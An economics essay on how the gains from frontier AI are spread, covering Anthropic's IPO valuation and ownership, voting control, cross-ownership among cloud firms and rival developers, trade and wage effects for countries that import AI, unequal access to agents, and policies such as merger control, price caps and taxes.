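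Even households that own shares usually can't buy into young AI companies. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell explains that more of a firm's value now comes from technology that outsiders find hard to judge. Small investors therefore offer less for such firms than large investors who can examine them closely, which gives the firms less reason to go public. While a firm stays private, its growth mainly enriches its founders, early employees and large backers.

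### What is Anthropic worth?

Two companies with frontier models listed their shares in 2026, SpaceX in June and Anthropic in November. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, but published estimates of its value at that price range from about $1.0 trillion to $1.5 trillion. The estimates differ because they count different shares, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

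| Shares counted | Number | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding, except those in a public benefit fund | 12.4 billion | $1.03 trillion |
| All outstanding | 13.2 billion | $1.10 trillion |
| All outstanding, plus extra shares the banks could sell | 13.4 billion | $1.11 trillion |
| All outstanding, plus shares Anthropic may still have to issue | 18.1 billion | $1.51 trillion |

The widest count of Anthropic's shares, called "fully diluted", includes employees' options, share awards that employees have not yet earned, and notes that Amazon can convert into shares. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) reports a valuation of $1.49 trillion on this basis.

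Mixing share counts can make a gain look like a loss. Smith (2026), in *AI people are very, very, very, very rich*, writes that Anthropic's value fell from $1.5 trillion to $1.175 trillion on its second day of trading. The first figure uses the widest share count, but the second includes only shares outstanding. The stock closed the second day at $88.91, down from $97.17 the day before but still 7% above the offer price. At that closing price, Anthropic was worth about $1.61 trillion on the widest count.

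The same problem affects comparisons with SpaceX. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) ranks Anthropic's $1.5 trillion second to SpaceX's $1.77 trillion. At SpaceX's offer price of $135, its valuation implies about 13.1 billion shares. If those are only the shares outstanding, the comparable figure for Anthropic is $1.1 trillion, and SpaceX was much further ahead than the reported figures imply. SpaceX also makes rockets, so AI accounts for only part of its value.

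### Who holds the claims on Anthropic?

The table uses the widest share count, including the extra shares the banks sold. This count is the best one for studying who benefits because much of the employees' wealth is in options and awards. The figures for founders and staff come from an estimate by Andrew Benson that Smith quotes, and the others come from the share numbers in the prospectus and Anthropic's closing announcement.

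| Holder | Approximate share of all claims |
|---|---|
| Amazon, including notes it has not yet converted | 19% |
| Employees' options and share awards | 17% |
| Seven co-founders | 10% |
| Google | 10% |
| Buyers in the public offering | 6% |
| Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC's investment arm (new shares only) | 1% |
| Everyone else, including earlier private investors | 37% |

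Amazon and Google together have a slightly larger claim than the founders and employees do. Press reports usually give their stakes as 14.6% and 13.4% of the outstanding stock.

Excluding the founders, Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees had an average of more than $44 million each at the offer price. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Hill that at least 598 of these employees had $100 million or more. Earlier hires typically had far more than recent ones. Benson's figures, scaled down from a $2 trillion valuation to $1.5 trillion, suggest roughly $150 million to $225 million for a typical employee hired in 2024, but $8 million to $15 million for one hired in 2026.

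Fore puts the combined wealth of founders and employees at $433 billion at the first day's closing price, or about $370 billion at the offer price. Most of this wealth had built up before the offering, though the article's headline describes it as an overnight gain. A private funding round in May had already valued Anthropic at $965 billion.

The article also cites a calculation by the investor Steve Rattner that this group owned more than the poorest third of Americans combined. The comparison reflects how little the poorest third own as well as how much Anthropic's staff own. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt overall, according to Trammell.

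### What did outside investors gain?

Early investors did far better than the public. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Amazon paid $6.2 billion for convertible notes that entitle it to 1.84 billion Anthropic shares, or about $3.37 a share. At $83 a share, that stock was worth almost 25 times what Amazon paid. Amazon and Google had a combined paper gain of about $260 billion on all their Anthropic stock, not counting most of Amazon's notes, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

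Anthropic (2026) announced that public investors paid $93.5 billion for their shares, including the extra shares the banks sold, and that seven suppliers paid another $26 billion in a private sale. At the second day's closing price, those public investors had gained about $6.7 billion in total. Someone who bought at the first day's close had lost 8.5% by then.

SpaceX's first-day buyers did better. The shares rose 19% to about $161, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX value surges past $2 trillion in historic IPO debut* (2026), so the $75 billion of shares sold gained about $14 billion. SpaceX had planned to reserve 30% of the sale for small investors, an unusually large share, which would have given them about $4 billion of that gain. The listing made Elon Musk the first trillionaire. He owned about 42% of the company beforehand, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing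 confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026). If he still held around 40% afterwards, his stake gained roughly $135 billion that day.

Index funds, which buy all the companies on a published list, spread ownership more widely. SpaceX qualified for fast entry to the Nasdaq 100, so millions of savers came to own a little of it. But each saver's stake is small. If a saver has $50,000 in a fund that holds 1% of its money in Anthropic, their stake is $500, and a doubling of Anthropic's share price adds another $500. Many indexes also weight a company by only the shares that are free to trade, which can be a small part of the total when the company first lists.

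Savers had already gained indirectly, because most index funds own Amazon and Alphabet. If American households owned all of both companies, in the same proportions as they own stocks generally, the $260 billion gain would come to about $106,000 for each household in the richest 1% and $39 for each household in the poorest half. Many shareholders live abroad, so American households gained less than this.

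Pension funds broaden ownership less than their size suggests. A retired teacher whose pension depends on salary and years of service gets the same pension even if the fund's AI shares double in value. The gain mostly benefits the employer or the taxpayers, who would otherwise pay more into the fund. People with individual retirement accounts keep the gain, but richer workers tend to have much larger accounts.

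### Who has the votes?

Owning a share of the profits is different from controlling the company. Anthropic's founders control it partly through a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no right to profits. Their wealth comes from their other shares. Amazon, Google and the other suppliers hold Class N stock, which carries the same right to profits as ordinary shares but generally no vote.

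Even Anthropic's founders can't choose its whole board. The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested, and its legal form requires the board to weigh the public interest against shareholders' profits. This could lead the company to give up some profit, though it has no obligation to spread ownership.

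Control of SpaceX is more concentrated. Musk's Class B shares have ten votes each, and in its *S-1/A* filing SpaceX expected him to hold 82.4% of the votes after the listing. That is enough to elect or remove a majority of the board (Fortune, 2026). Public buyers provided $75 billion and got almost no say in how SpaceX would use it.

Listing a company on the stock market can therefore spread its profits without spreading control. Votes don't directly add to anyone's income, but the shareholders who control them decide how much the company pays its executives, whether it pays dividends and what it lobbies for.

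### Why would a company own part of its rival?

Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic partly because it buys computing power from them. But both also sell models that compete with Anthropic's Claude, and owning a stake in a rival weakens a company's incentive to take the rival's customers.

Suppose a customer is worth $100 in profit to either Google or Anthropic. If Google wins the customer from Anthropic, it gains $100 as a seller but loses $13.40 as the owner of 13.4% of Anthropic. Google still competes because winning is worth $86.60, but it will spend less to win. This doesn't require voting rights in Anthropic, because the stake changes Google's behavior without Google having to influence Anthropic's. Anthropic has no comparable stake in Google, so it doesn't have the same reason to hold back.

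Google's other business with Anthropic can add to the effect. Lichtenberg reports that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee on each sale. So Google may also lose a fee when a customer leaves Claude for Gemini. The rent Anthropic pays for Google's data centers matters less here because Anthropic has to make minimum payments.

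The cloud companies could also use their position against Anthropic. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that they can see its prices and contract terms on their platforms, and might put their own computing needs first. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry into these partnerships, told Axios that the ownership stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. But Amazon and Google would lose a great deal if Anthropic failed, so they have a reason to keep a strong competitor in business.

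Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. It held about 27% of OpenAI after its October 2025 restructuring, though later share sales have probably reduced that stake. In November 2026 Microsoft also bought $1 billion of Anthropic's stock, which is less than 0.1% of the company and too little to change how hard Microsoft competes.

Nvidia paid $10 billion for 0.9% of Anthropic and also owns shares in OpenAI and the cloud company CoreWeave. It mainly sells to developers instead of competing with them, so the worry is that during a shortage it could favor customers it partly owns. But with gross margins near 75%, Nvidia earns far more from selling a chip than from a 0.9% share of whatever Anthropic makes with it, so it still has good reason to sell to whoever pays most.

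Some suppliers' investments in Anthropic also help it buy or lease their equipment. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic installed AMD's chips. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic for about $125 billion over five years, offers to finance some of the rent, and now owns $1 billion of its stock. These arrangements help Anthropic grow, but they also mean that a fall in demand for Claude would hurt both the suppliers' sales and the value of their Anthropic stock.

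### Do shared shareholders soften competition?

Large fund managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard hold shares in Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, a pattern known as common ownership. A shareholder with equal stakes in two rivals gains nothing when one takes profit from the other, and loses if a price war reduces the profits of both.

The Cournot example from earlier shows what could happen if managers took this into account. Suppose each firm values $1 of a rival's profit as much as *λ* dollars of its own. With the same demand and costs as before, each of *n* identical firms sells

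*q* = 80 / (*n* + 1 + *λ*(*n* − 1))

The table shows the results for five firms.

| Weight on rivals' profits (*λ*) | Price | Profit of all five firms, before fixed costs | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 889 | 2,222 |
| 0.2 | 41.2 | 1,246 | 1,730 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 1,500 | 1,250 |
| 1 | 60 | 1,600 | 800 |

At a weight of 0.2, five firms charge slightly more than the 40 that three fully independent firms charge. At a weight of 1, the five firms behave like a monopoly. Counting companies would then greatly overstate how much competition there is.

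Researchers disagree about whether managers behave this way. The modern debate began with airlines. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu compared ticket prices on American routes with how far the same investors owned the airlines flying them. They estimated that common ownership had raised fares by 3% to 7%. To separate its effect from other causes, they used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another large fund manager, which changed the overlap between airlines' shareholders for reasons largely unrelated to particular routes.

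Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone challenged the result in 2022. The measure of common ownership combines investors' stakes with airlines' market shares, and they found that the link with fares came from the market shares, not the stakes. Market shares and fares can move together for many reasons, such as a rise in demand on one route. Critics also doubt that a fund with a few percent of an airline could persuade its managers to raise fares. Supporters reply that shareholders may only need to approve pay that gives managers little reward for beating rivals.

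The airline evidence is too contested to support a similar estimate for AI. The theory is also less likely to apply to AI because diversified funds don't control any of the five frontier developers. Founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's. Those in control may still have other reasons to avoid a price war.

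Direct stakes such as Google's are a more serious concern because they can soften competition even without voting rights and are much larger relative to the company. Even so, developers cut prices sharply in late 2026 with these stakes in place. This suggests that any softening of competition has been limited so far, though prices might have fallen faster without the stakes.

### Do new firms displace old fortunes?

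New entrepreneurs break up old concentrations of wealth, though Trammell notes that they also add to inequality within their own generation. Anthropic's founders, for example, had worked at OpenAI, and if they had stayed, much of the value they created would have gone to OpenAI's owners.

Having several developers therefore creates more rich people from different backgrounds and gives investors more companies to back. OpenAI is aiming for a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it lists, and Smith names several younger AI companies worth tens of billions, including Cognition at $48 billion and Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion.

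Replacing one fortune with another of the same size leaves wealth just as unequal. The holders of the old fortunes have also shared in the new ones. Amazon and Google together have a larger claim on Anthropic than its founders and employees do, and Google's parent, Alphabet, still owns a leading developer of its own. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company, which would reduce their wealth far more than any competitor has so far.

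Anthropic's employees are a broader group than the owners of most large fortunes, but they amount to about 0.004% of American households, and the largest gains went to people who joined within a few years of the company's founding. Competition can keep replacing old fortunes only if new companies keep reaching the frontier, and very few have done so since 2023.

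## What do countries and users without their own AI firms gain?

Countries that import AI can gain cheaper goods and services, and competition among foreign suppliers lowers the price they pay for AI. Competition does not protect workers whom AI displaces, or exports that depend on cheap labor. Poorer countries have fewer jobs at risk than rich ones but also smaller expected gains, mainly because they use AI less.

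### AI as an import

Athey and Scott Morton model a country that buys all its AI from abroad. It has two sectors, which sell only at home and employ both skilled and unskilled workers. The first has many firms that sell slightly different products, as banks and insurers do, and can use AI. The second, which might include restaurants and care homes, cannot use AI.

A firm that adopts AI stops employing unskilled workers altogether. Its cost per unit becomes

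*cost = skilled labor per unit × skilled wage + AI usage fee*

If the foreign supplier charges a low fee, the firm's costs and prices fall, and new firms enter with more products. The displaced workers all move to the second sector, where each additional worker adds less output than the last, so their wage falls. None of the supplier's profits return as income for local people.

A firm deciding whether to adopt AI ignores how its choice affects other people's wages and the amount of money leaving the country. Adoption can therefore make sense for each firm and still leave the country worse off.

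The fees are small so far. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is about 0.1% of world output at an annual rate. The model is more useful for a future in which AI does a large part of a country's work.

### How workers can lose twice

The table's figures come from a worked example that solves a simplified version of the model, not from the paper. Two-fifths of workers are skilled, everyone earns the same before AI, and half of all spending goes to the sector that can use AI. That sector starts with three unskilled workers for every skilled one. Supplying the AI costs 13% of the wages it originally replaces. Competing suppliers charge that amount, while a single supplier charges 69% of those wages. The paper leaves out exports and doesn't specify how the country pays for its AI, so the example assumes the country pays with goods from the second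 sector.

| Adjusted for prices, before AI = 100 | Before AI | Many foreign suppliers | One foreign supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled wage | 100 | 81 | 74 |
| Skilled wage | 100 | 238 | 154 |
| Total domestic income | 100 | 144 | 106 |
| AI fees, compared with domestic income | 0% | 6% | 20% |

Cheap AI lowers the unskilled wage from 100 to 81. If one supplier then takes over the market and raises its price, the wage falls again, to 74. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm". In Jackson and Kanik's model, by contrast, a higher AI price protects the workers whom AI can replace, because employers go back to hiring some of them.

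Here, by contrast, adoption is all or nothing. The supplier keeps its price just low enough for firms to keep using AI, so no jobs come back, but everyone pays more for the products. Only a price high enough to stop adoption would restore the old wage, and the supplier has no reason to charge that much.

Double harm requires three conditions. Displaced workers' pay has to fall by more than cheap AI lowers their cost of living. The sector using AI has to take up enough of household budgets for its prices to matter. Skilled and unskilled workers also have to be fairly good substitutes in the other sector. A higher AI price shrinks the AI-using sector and sends some of its skilled workers to the other one. If that sector needs both kinds of worker in fixed proportions, the newcomers make unskilled workers more valuable, which can offset the harm.

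This result is harder to get if both sectors sell at fixed world prices. Cheaper AI then always raises national income, and the result requires the AI-using sector to change its mix of workers twice. In Athey and Scott Morton's numerical example, a unit of output takes 0.40 units of skilled labor and 1.20 of unskilled labor without AI, 1.00 and 0.40 with moderate use of AI, and 0.15 and 0.45 with heavy use. If AI then becomes more expensive, the sector shrinks while it is again relying mostly on unskilled workers.

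Competition widens the wage gap in the table: skilled workers earn 2.9 times as much as unskilled workers with many suppliers, and 2.1 times as much with one. But both groups are better off with many suppliers, so the wage gap alone is not a reliable way to tell which market is better for the country's poorer workers.

### Why capping one fee is not enough

An AI supplier can charge for usage, as developers do when they bill by the token, or charge each firm a fixed access fee. A usage fee makes every unit of output more expensive. An access fee makes it harder for small firms to cover their fixed costs, so fewer enter and customers have less choice.

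In the model, each firm also pays a fixed license fee at home, which goes back to residents. The number of firms is proportional to

*national income ÷ (license fee + access fee)*

If the access fee equals the license fee, the country has half as many firms as it would without an access fee, even if national income stays the same.

The supplier can't raise its fees without limit, because firms could go back to hiring people. Athey and Scott Morton call the highest combinations that firms will accept the adoption frontier. If the elasticity of substitution between the firms' products is 3, the frontier is

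*highest usage fee = cost without AI × √(license fee ÷ (license fee + access fee)) − cost of skilled labor with AI*

Suppose a unit costs 1 to produce without AI, and the skilled labor needed with AI costs 0.40. With no access fee, the supplier can charge a usage fee of up to 0.60. That limit falls to 0.31 if the access fee equals the license fee, and to 0.10 if the access fee is three times the license fee. If a government caps the usage fee at 0.10, the supplier can recover some of the loss by raising its access fee to three times the license fee, so the government has to watch both fees to limit what the supplier takes.

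Displaced workers also limit the fees AI developers can charge. As more firms adopt AI, unskilled wages fall, so AI saves each firm less. In the worked example, a firm would pay up to 100% of the original wages of the workers AI replaces if it were the first to adopt, but only up to 69% if all its rivals already had.

### What competing suppliers cannot change

Rival suppliers push both fees toward cost, which lowers prices, lets more firms enter and keeps more money in the country. But the suppliers still have to pay for chips and electricity, so in the example, fees equal to 6% of domestic income go abroad even with full competition. The unskilled wage also stays at 81 instead of returning to 100.

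The main model leaves out a further loss through exports. If AI lowers the world price of call-center work, countries that export it earn less. Competition among AI suppliers could increase this loss by lowering the price further.

A small country may also have fewer suppliers to choose from than there are worldwide. Athey and Scott Morton point out that some global companies may not bother to adapt or distribute their products there. If local firms lose the skills to do the work without AI, the country will find it harder to refuse a later price increase.

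### Would automation end catch-up growth?

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that AI could stop or reverse this trend by making poor countries' abundant labor less valuable.

In their simplest model, output per worker is *k*^*α*, where *k* is the world's capital per worker and *α* is capital's share of income. The wage is therefore

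*wage* = (1 − *α*) × *k*^*α*

Suppose *k* is 4 and a new technology raises *α* from 0.4 to 0.5. Output per worker rises by 15%, from 1.74 to 2.00, but the wage falls by 4%, from 1.04 to 1.00. A country that owns no capital and lives by selling labor-intensive goods becomes poorer even though the world becomes richer. A government could tax the winners and compensate the losers within its own country, but no government can do this across borders.

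The result depends on how much capital the world has. If *k* were 10, the same technology would raise the wage by 5%. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that workers gain in the long run if capital and labor are the only inputs and the return on capital eventually settles at its old level. If production also needs something scarce, such as land or minerals, the owners of that scarce input may take the gains instead. Korinek and Stiglitz also think China's economy has changed enough for it to be among the winners.

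Trammell and Patel go further and predict that full automation would remove the advantage that has let poor countries catch up. These countries had many workers with little equipment, so imported machines and methods made those workers much more productive. If machines no longer needed workers, two countries that saved the same share of their income and earned the same return would grow at the same rate, so one that started with ten times as much capital per person would stay ten times as rich.

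Countries with valuable natural resources might still catch up. American companies are building data centers in the Gulf states because of their oil, for example. But such resources earn only a small share of world income, and foreigners own much of poor countries' resources, including about half of South Africa's.

This argument doesn't depend on how many AI developers there are. Competition among them could make robots cheaper, but for rich countries too. Today's economy is still far from full automation, though, so current estimates are a better guide to the next few years.

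### What do current estimates show?

*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, estimates that AI's effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries. The estimate accounts for which industries AI affects, how well prepared each country is, and its access to data and technology. Better preparation and access would narrow the difference but probably not close it.

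The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of estimates for AI's effect on growth in the 2020s. In the most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies, and from 4.1% to 4.9% in emerging and developing economies. Poorer economies would still grow faster, but they would catch up more slowly. The ratio between a rich economy's total output and a poor one's would halve in about 25 years at the original rates, and in about 56 years at the higher rates. In the least optimistic scenario, advanced economies gain only 0.1 percentage points a year, so AI would hardly affect catch-up.

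About two-thirds of the difference in expected productivity gains between richer and poorer countries comes from lower use of AI in poorer countries. Most of the rest comes from differences in the kinds of work people do. The OECD's *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025) also projects smaller gains for poorer countries because they have few knowledge-intensive services, such as finance and consulting.

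The same mix of work shields them from job losses. According to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. It could make workers more productive in 16.2% of jobs in the poorer group and 18.7% in the richer one. That is 3.6 jobs with a likely productivity gain for each job at risk in poorer countries, compared with 1.3 in rich ones.

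The jobs at risk matter out of proportion to their number because they are often among the best available. In Kenya, finance, information technology and professional services provided only 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019. In the Philippines, call centers and other outsourced office work employ about 1.3 million people.

Early evidence on how AI affects outsourcing is mixed. One large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, but this is weak evidence about outsourcing as a whole because a single platform can lose work to competitors. In South Asia, monthly job listings fell by about 20% for the white-collar occupations that AI can most easily replace. Other studies cited by the World Bank find no measurable effect on outsourcing, or suggest that AI could increase it by making overseas workers more productive.

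Some countries without leading AI developers also earn money from the AI boom by exporting products used to build AI systems. Developing countries supply about half of the world's exports of these products. China, which does have leading developers, is the largest exporter among them, followed by Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand.

Gains for a country may not reach most of its people. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) finds that AI could widen inequality between skilled and unskilled workers, and between older people who own assets and younger people who live on wages.

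### Can cheap expertise help poor countries most?

Optimists argue that AI is most valuable where experts are scarce. It may save a patient in London a trip to the doctor, but it may give a villager with no doctor nearby medical advice for the first time.

Some trials support this. In Ghana, an AI mathematics tutor called Rori works by text message on basic phones. Students who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained almost a year of learning, at about $5 per student. Nuru, a phone app that works offline, diagnosed diseased leaves more accurately than agricultural advisers did.

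Access to AI doesn't guarantee that people benefit from it. In Kenya, researchers gave small business owners an AI assistant that offered advice through WhatsApp. It helped businesses that were already doing well but hurt weaker ones, whose owners were more likely to follow generic advice that didn't suit them. Good evidence of AI's effects is scarce in medicine, where only 0.2% of articles on AI measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

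The World Bank's most optimistic estimate is that AI would add 0.8 percentage points a year to developing countries' growth, making their economies about 8% larger after ten years than they would otherwise be. That is much more modest than its claim that AI could let these countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. The claim is easier to defend for particular services, such as tutoring, than for whole economies.

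Price is no longer the main obstacle to simple uses of AI. By late 2024, a million tokens from a model as good as the original ChatGPT cost about $0.07, so a tutoring session of 10,000 tokens would cost less than a tenth of a cent. But 32% of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity in 2024, and 68% had no reliable internet connection, so another competing developer would do little for these schools.

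### Who can use the best models and the most agents?

People may have very unequal access to AI even if everyone can use some of it. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) studies access to AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It distinguishes whether people can use an agent at all, how good the agent is, and how many they can run.

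The same price takes a much larger share of income in a poor country. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, which is 0.3% of an $80,000 income but 24% of a $1,000 income. Free versions help, but they are usually weaker or have usage limits.

Running many of the best agents quickly becomes expensive. An agent that produces a million tokens a day with GPT-6.2 Astra costs at least $40 a day, and a hundred of them cost at least $4,000 a day. Luna, at an eightieth of Astra's price, would produce the same amount for $0.50 a day per agent, so a small business could afford several. Several weaker agents can sometimes outperform one better agent, especially if they work in different ways, but adding more copies of the same agent helps less and less.

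These differences matter most when agents act against each other. If a landlord's agent can compare thousands of leases and a tenant's agent can only check the wording, the landlord will probably negotiate better terms. Sharp and colleagues note that cheap agents could also help the weaker side by comparing offers, spotting misleading prices or filling in forms for public benefits. They expect broad access to basic agents but lasting inequality in the most valuable uses.

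Competition among developers makes basic agents cheaper, but it also gives each developer a reason to offer premium versions to customers who will pay more. Even if every developer sold at cost, a hundred agents would cost about a hundred times as much as one, because they would use about a hundred times as much computing.

Security concerns, as well as price, can limit access to the best models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put the model's ability to exploit software flaws about seven months ahead of the trend, but found its practical advantage in discovering them unclear. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that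 sent some requests to a weaker model.

The restriction made it harder for criminals to misuse the model, but it also gave the chosen organizations a head start of about two months. A hospital or a small country's tax office that was not on the list had to wait, even though it might run the same vulnerable software. Sharp and colleagues add that governments might in future let developers export only weaker versions of their agents. Having several developers in one country would offer little protection, because the same export rules would apply to all of them.

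### Do open-weight models close the gap?

Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, reduce a country's dependence on any one developer. They trail the best public models by only months, and a foreign company cannot withdraw a model that someone has already downloaded. Local developers can also adapt them. Southeast Asia's SEA-LION models, for example, sometimes outperform the largest global models in local languages.

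Downloading a large model is much easier than running it. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte of memory. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 of them to fit. At $2 an hour each, they cost about $228,000 a year, or $228 per person if 1,000 regular users share them. That is slightly less than the $240 a year for a $20 monthly subscription. A cloud company can spread the cost over many more users, and small models can run on a laptop or phone.

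American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a developing country that runs a Chinese model may still rent the chips from an American company. In terms of Athey and Scott Morton's economic model, open weights bring the usage fee closer to the cost of computing, but much of what the country pays still goes abroad. Open weights also don't bring back the jobs that AI replaces.

The supply of good open-weight models may not last. The World Bank reports that the share of notable new models that were open fell from 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025. Meta, which had released several strong open models, launched its Muse Spark model without releasing the weights. A country can keep using models it has already downloaded for schoolwork or farming advice, but for fraud detection and cyberdefense it needs models that keep up with those its attackers use.

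## Which policies would spread the gains when several firms compete?

Competition policy can keep AI suppliers' rents low, but spreading the rest of the gains requires taxes, transfers or wider ownership. In Jackson and Kanik's model, competition combined with redistribution can leave every group of workers better off than monopoly does. As of late 2026, the most ambitious proposals are still bills, research papers or company pledges.

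### Keeping rents low

Merger control stops rivals from combining. In the earlier Cournot example, a merger that turned five firms into four would raise the price from 33.3 to 36. Buyers would lose 174, and 135 of that would go to the firms' owners as extra profit.

If American regulators measured market shares by compute, any merger between two of the five frontier developers would meet their presumption of harm. Even a merger of the two smallest, which have 16% and 10% of the five developers' compute, would add 2 × 16 × 10 = 320 points to the HHI, above the presumption's threshold of 100. Merger control works less well against deals that aren't formally mergers, such as Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection's staff in 2024. Blocking a merger also has a drawback if the smaller firm can't afford to stay at the frontier alone.

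Governments could also limit exclusive contracts, for example by barring a cloud company from requiring a developer to buy all its computing from that company. Developers could then choose among suppliers, but cloud companies might invest less in developers. Such limits are less urgent now that OpenAI uses several suppliers.

An access rule would require a cloud company that sells its own models to supply rival developers on equal terms. This would prevent favoritism during a shortage, but it wouldn't increase the supply of chips. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as equal terms for customers that differ in size and in how far ahead they commit to buying.

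A price cap is the most direct way to reduce rents. In Jackson and Kanik's model, capping a monopolist's price at the competitive level produces the same wages and output as full competition. In the earlier example, that means cutting the price of AI from 0.35 to 0.25. Setting the cap would be hard because costs fall so quickly. If they fell fivefold a year, a cap set at cost would be more than twice the cost six months later. A cap at running cost would also leave no money for research, which is why Goldstein and Salib defend some temporary market power. A country that imports AI would have to cap access fees as well as usage fees.

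### Why a profit tax is too small at first

A profit tax takes part of the supplier's monopoly rent but doesn't make AI cheaper, because a monopolist that keeps half its profit still earns the most by charging the same price. Only a 100% tax removes the reason to restrict sales. Jackson and Kanik assume that the monopolist would then choose the competitive output, but a real company with nothing to gain might also stop controlling its costs or improving its product.

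The revenue could compensate substitutable workers, whose wage was 0.50 before AI. The table shows results from the earlier example for a monopolist at several levels of AI productivity. Employers start using AI when its productivity passes 1.

| AI productivity | Monopoly profit | Loss of substitutable workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 5.9 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

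At a productivity of 1.5, taking the whole profit would cover only about a fifth of the loss. Profit is the amount sold times the gain on each unit, and both are tiny when AI has only just become worth using. But wages start to fall in proportion as soon as AI competes with workers. In Jackson and Kanik's simulation, profit covers the loss only when productivity is above about 5.9.

Taxing today's developers would raise even less revenue, because OpenAI and Anthropic earn little or no rent so far. A tax on AI rents would therefore have to reach suppliers of computing, such as Nvidia. Jackson and Kanik likewise suggest that a tax on the gains from AI should cover scarce inputs as well as the wages of AI builders.

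### Taxing the workers who gain

Jackson and Kanik use a tax on complementary workers to make up substitutable workers' losses. At a productivity of 4 with many suppliers, complementary workers earn 1.00 and substitutable workers earn 0.25. A 25% tax on complementary workers would restore substitutable workers to 0.50 and leave complementary workers with 0.75, more than the 0.50 they earned before AI. Under an untaxed monopoly, restoring substitutable workers to 0.50 would leave complementary workers with only 0.57.

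| Market | Substitutable workers, after transfers | Complementary workers, after taxes | Owners' profit, after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier, no profit tax | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| One supplier, 50% profit tax | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Many suppliers | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |

Workers have 0.18 more to share under competition than under an untaxed monopoly. About two-thirds of this was the monopolist's profit, and the rest is extra output. A government could divide it so that both groups of workers do better than under monopoly, which reverses the earlier finding that monopoly protects substitutable workers. But if the government promotes competition without redistributing, substitutable workers end up worse off than under monopoly.

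The tax rate also depends on the government's aim. The government could restore substitutable workers to their old wage of 0.50 or give both groups the same income, as they had before AI. The table shows the rate each aim requires with many suppliers.

| AI productivity | Tax that restores the old wage | Tax that shares the gains equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% |
| 9 | 22% | 44% |
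| 16 | 19% | 47% |

The first rate peaks and then falls, because complementary workers' pay eventually grows much faster than the other workers' losses. The second keeps rising because the wage gap keeps widening.

These rates are probably too low for a real economy. The example has equal numbers of complementary and substitutable workers, and Jackson and Kanik find that the required rate rises when there are more substitutable workers. They also assume that taxes don't change how much people work. Highly paid engineers might work less or move abroad, and a tax on cash salaries alone would miss the company shares that make up much of their pay.

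If a fifth of substitutable workers retrained as complementary workers, the tax needed to restore the rest to 0.50 would fall from 25% to 17%. For people who can't retrain, OpenAI proposed safety-net programs that respond quickly to job losses, alongside a public wealth fund, in an April 2026 paper covered in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The company had received more than 400 responses to the paper by June, according to OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

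Amodei of Anthropic went further in June, writing that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, many people will probably need long-term income support, which governments could fund by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax (Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026)).

### The case for and against taxing capital

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, with no conditions. In experiments, such payments generally improved well-being and had little effect on how much people worked, according to Growiec and colleagues, but no country has adopted one permanently. They argue that a basic income's effect on inequality depends mainly on who pays for it. The payment also has to grow with the economy. If average income doubles and the payment stays the same, it is worth half as much relative to average income.

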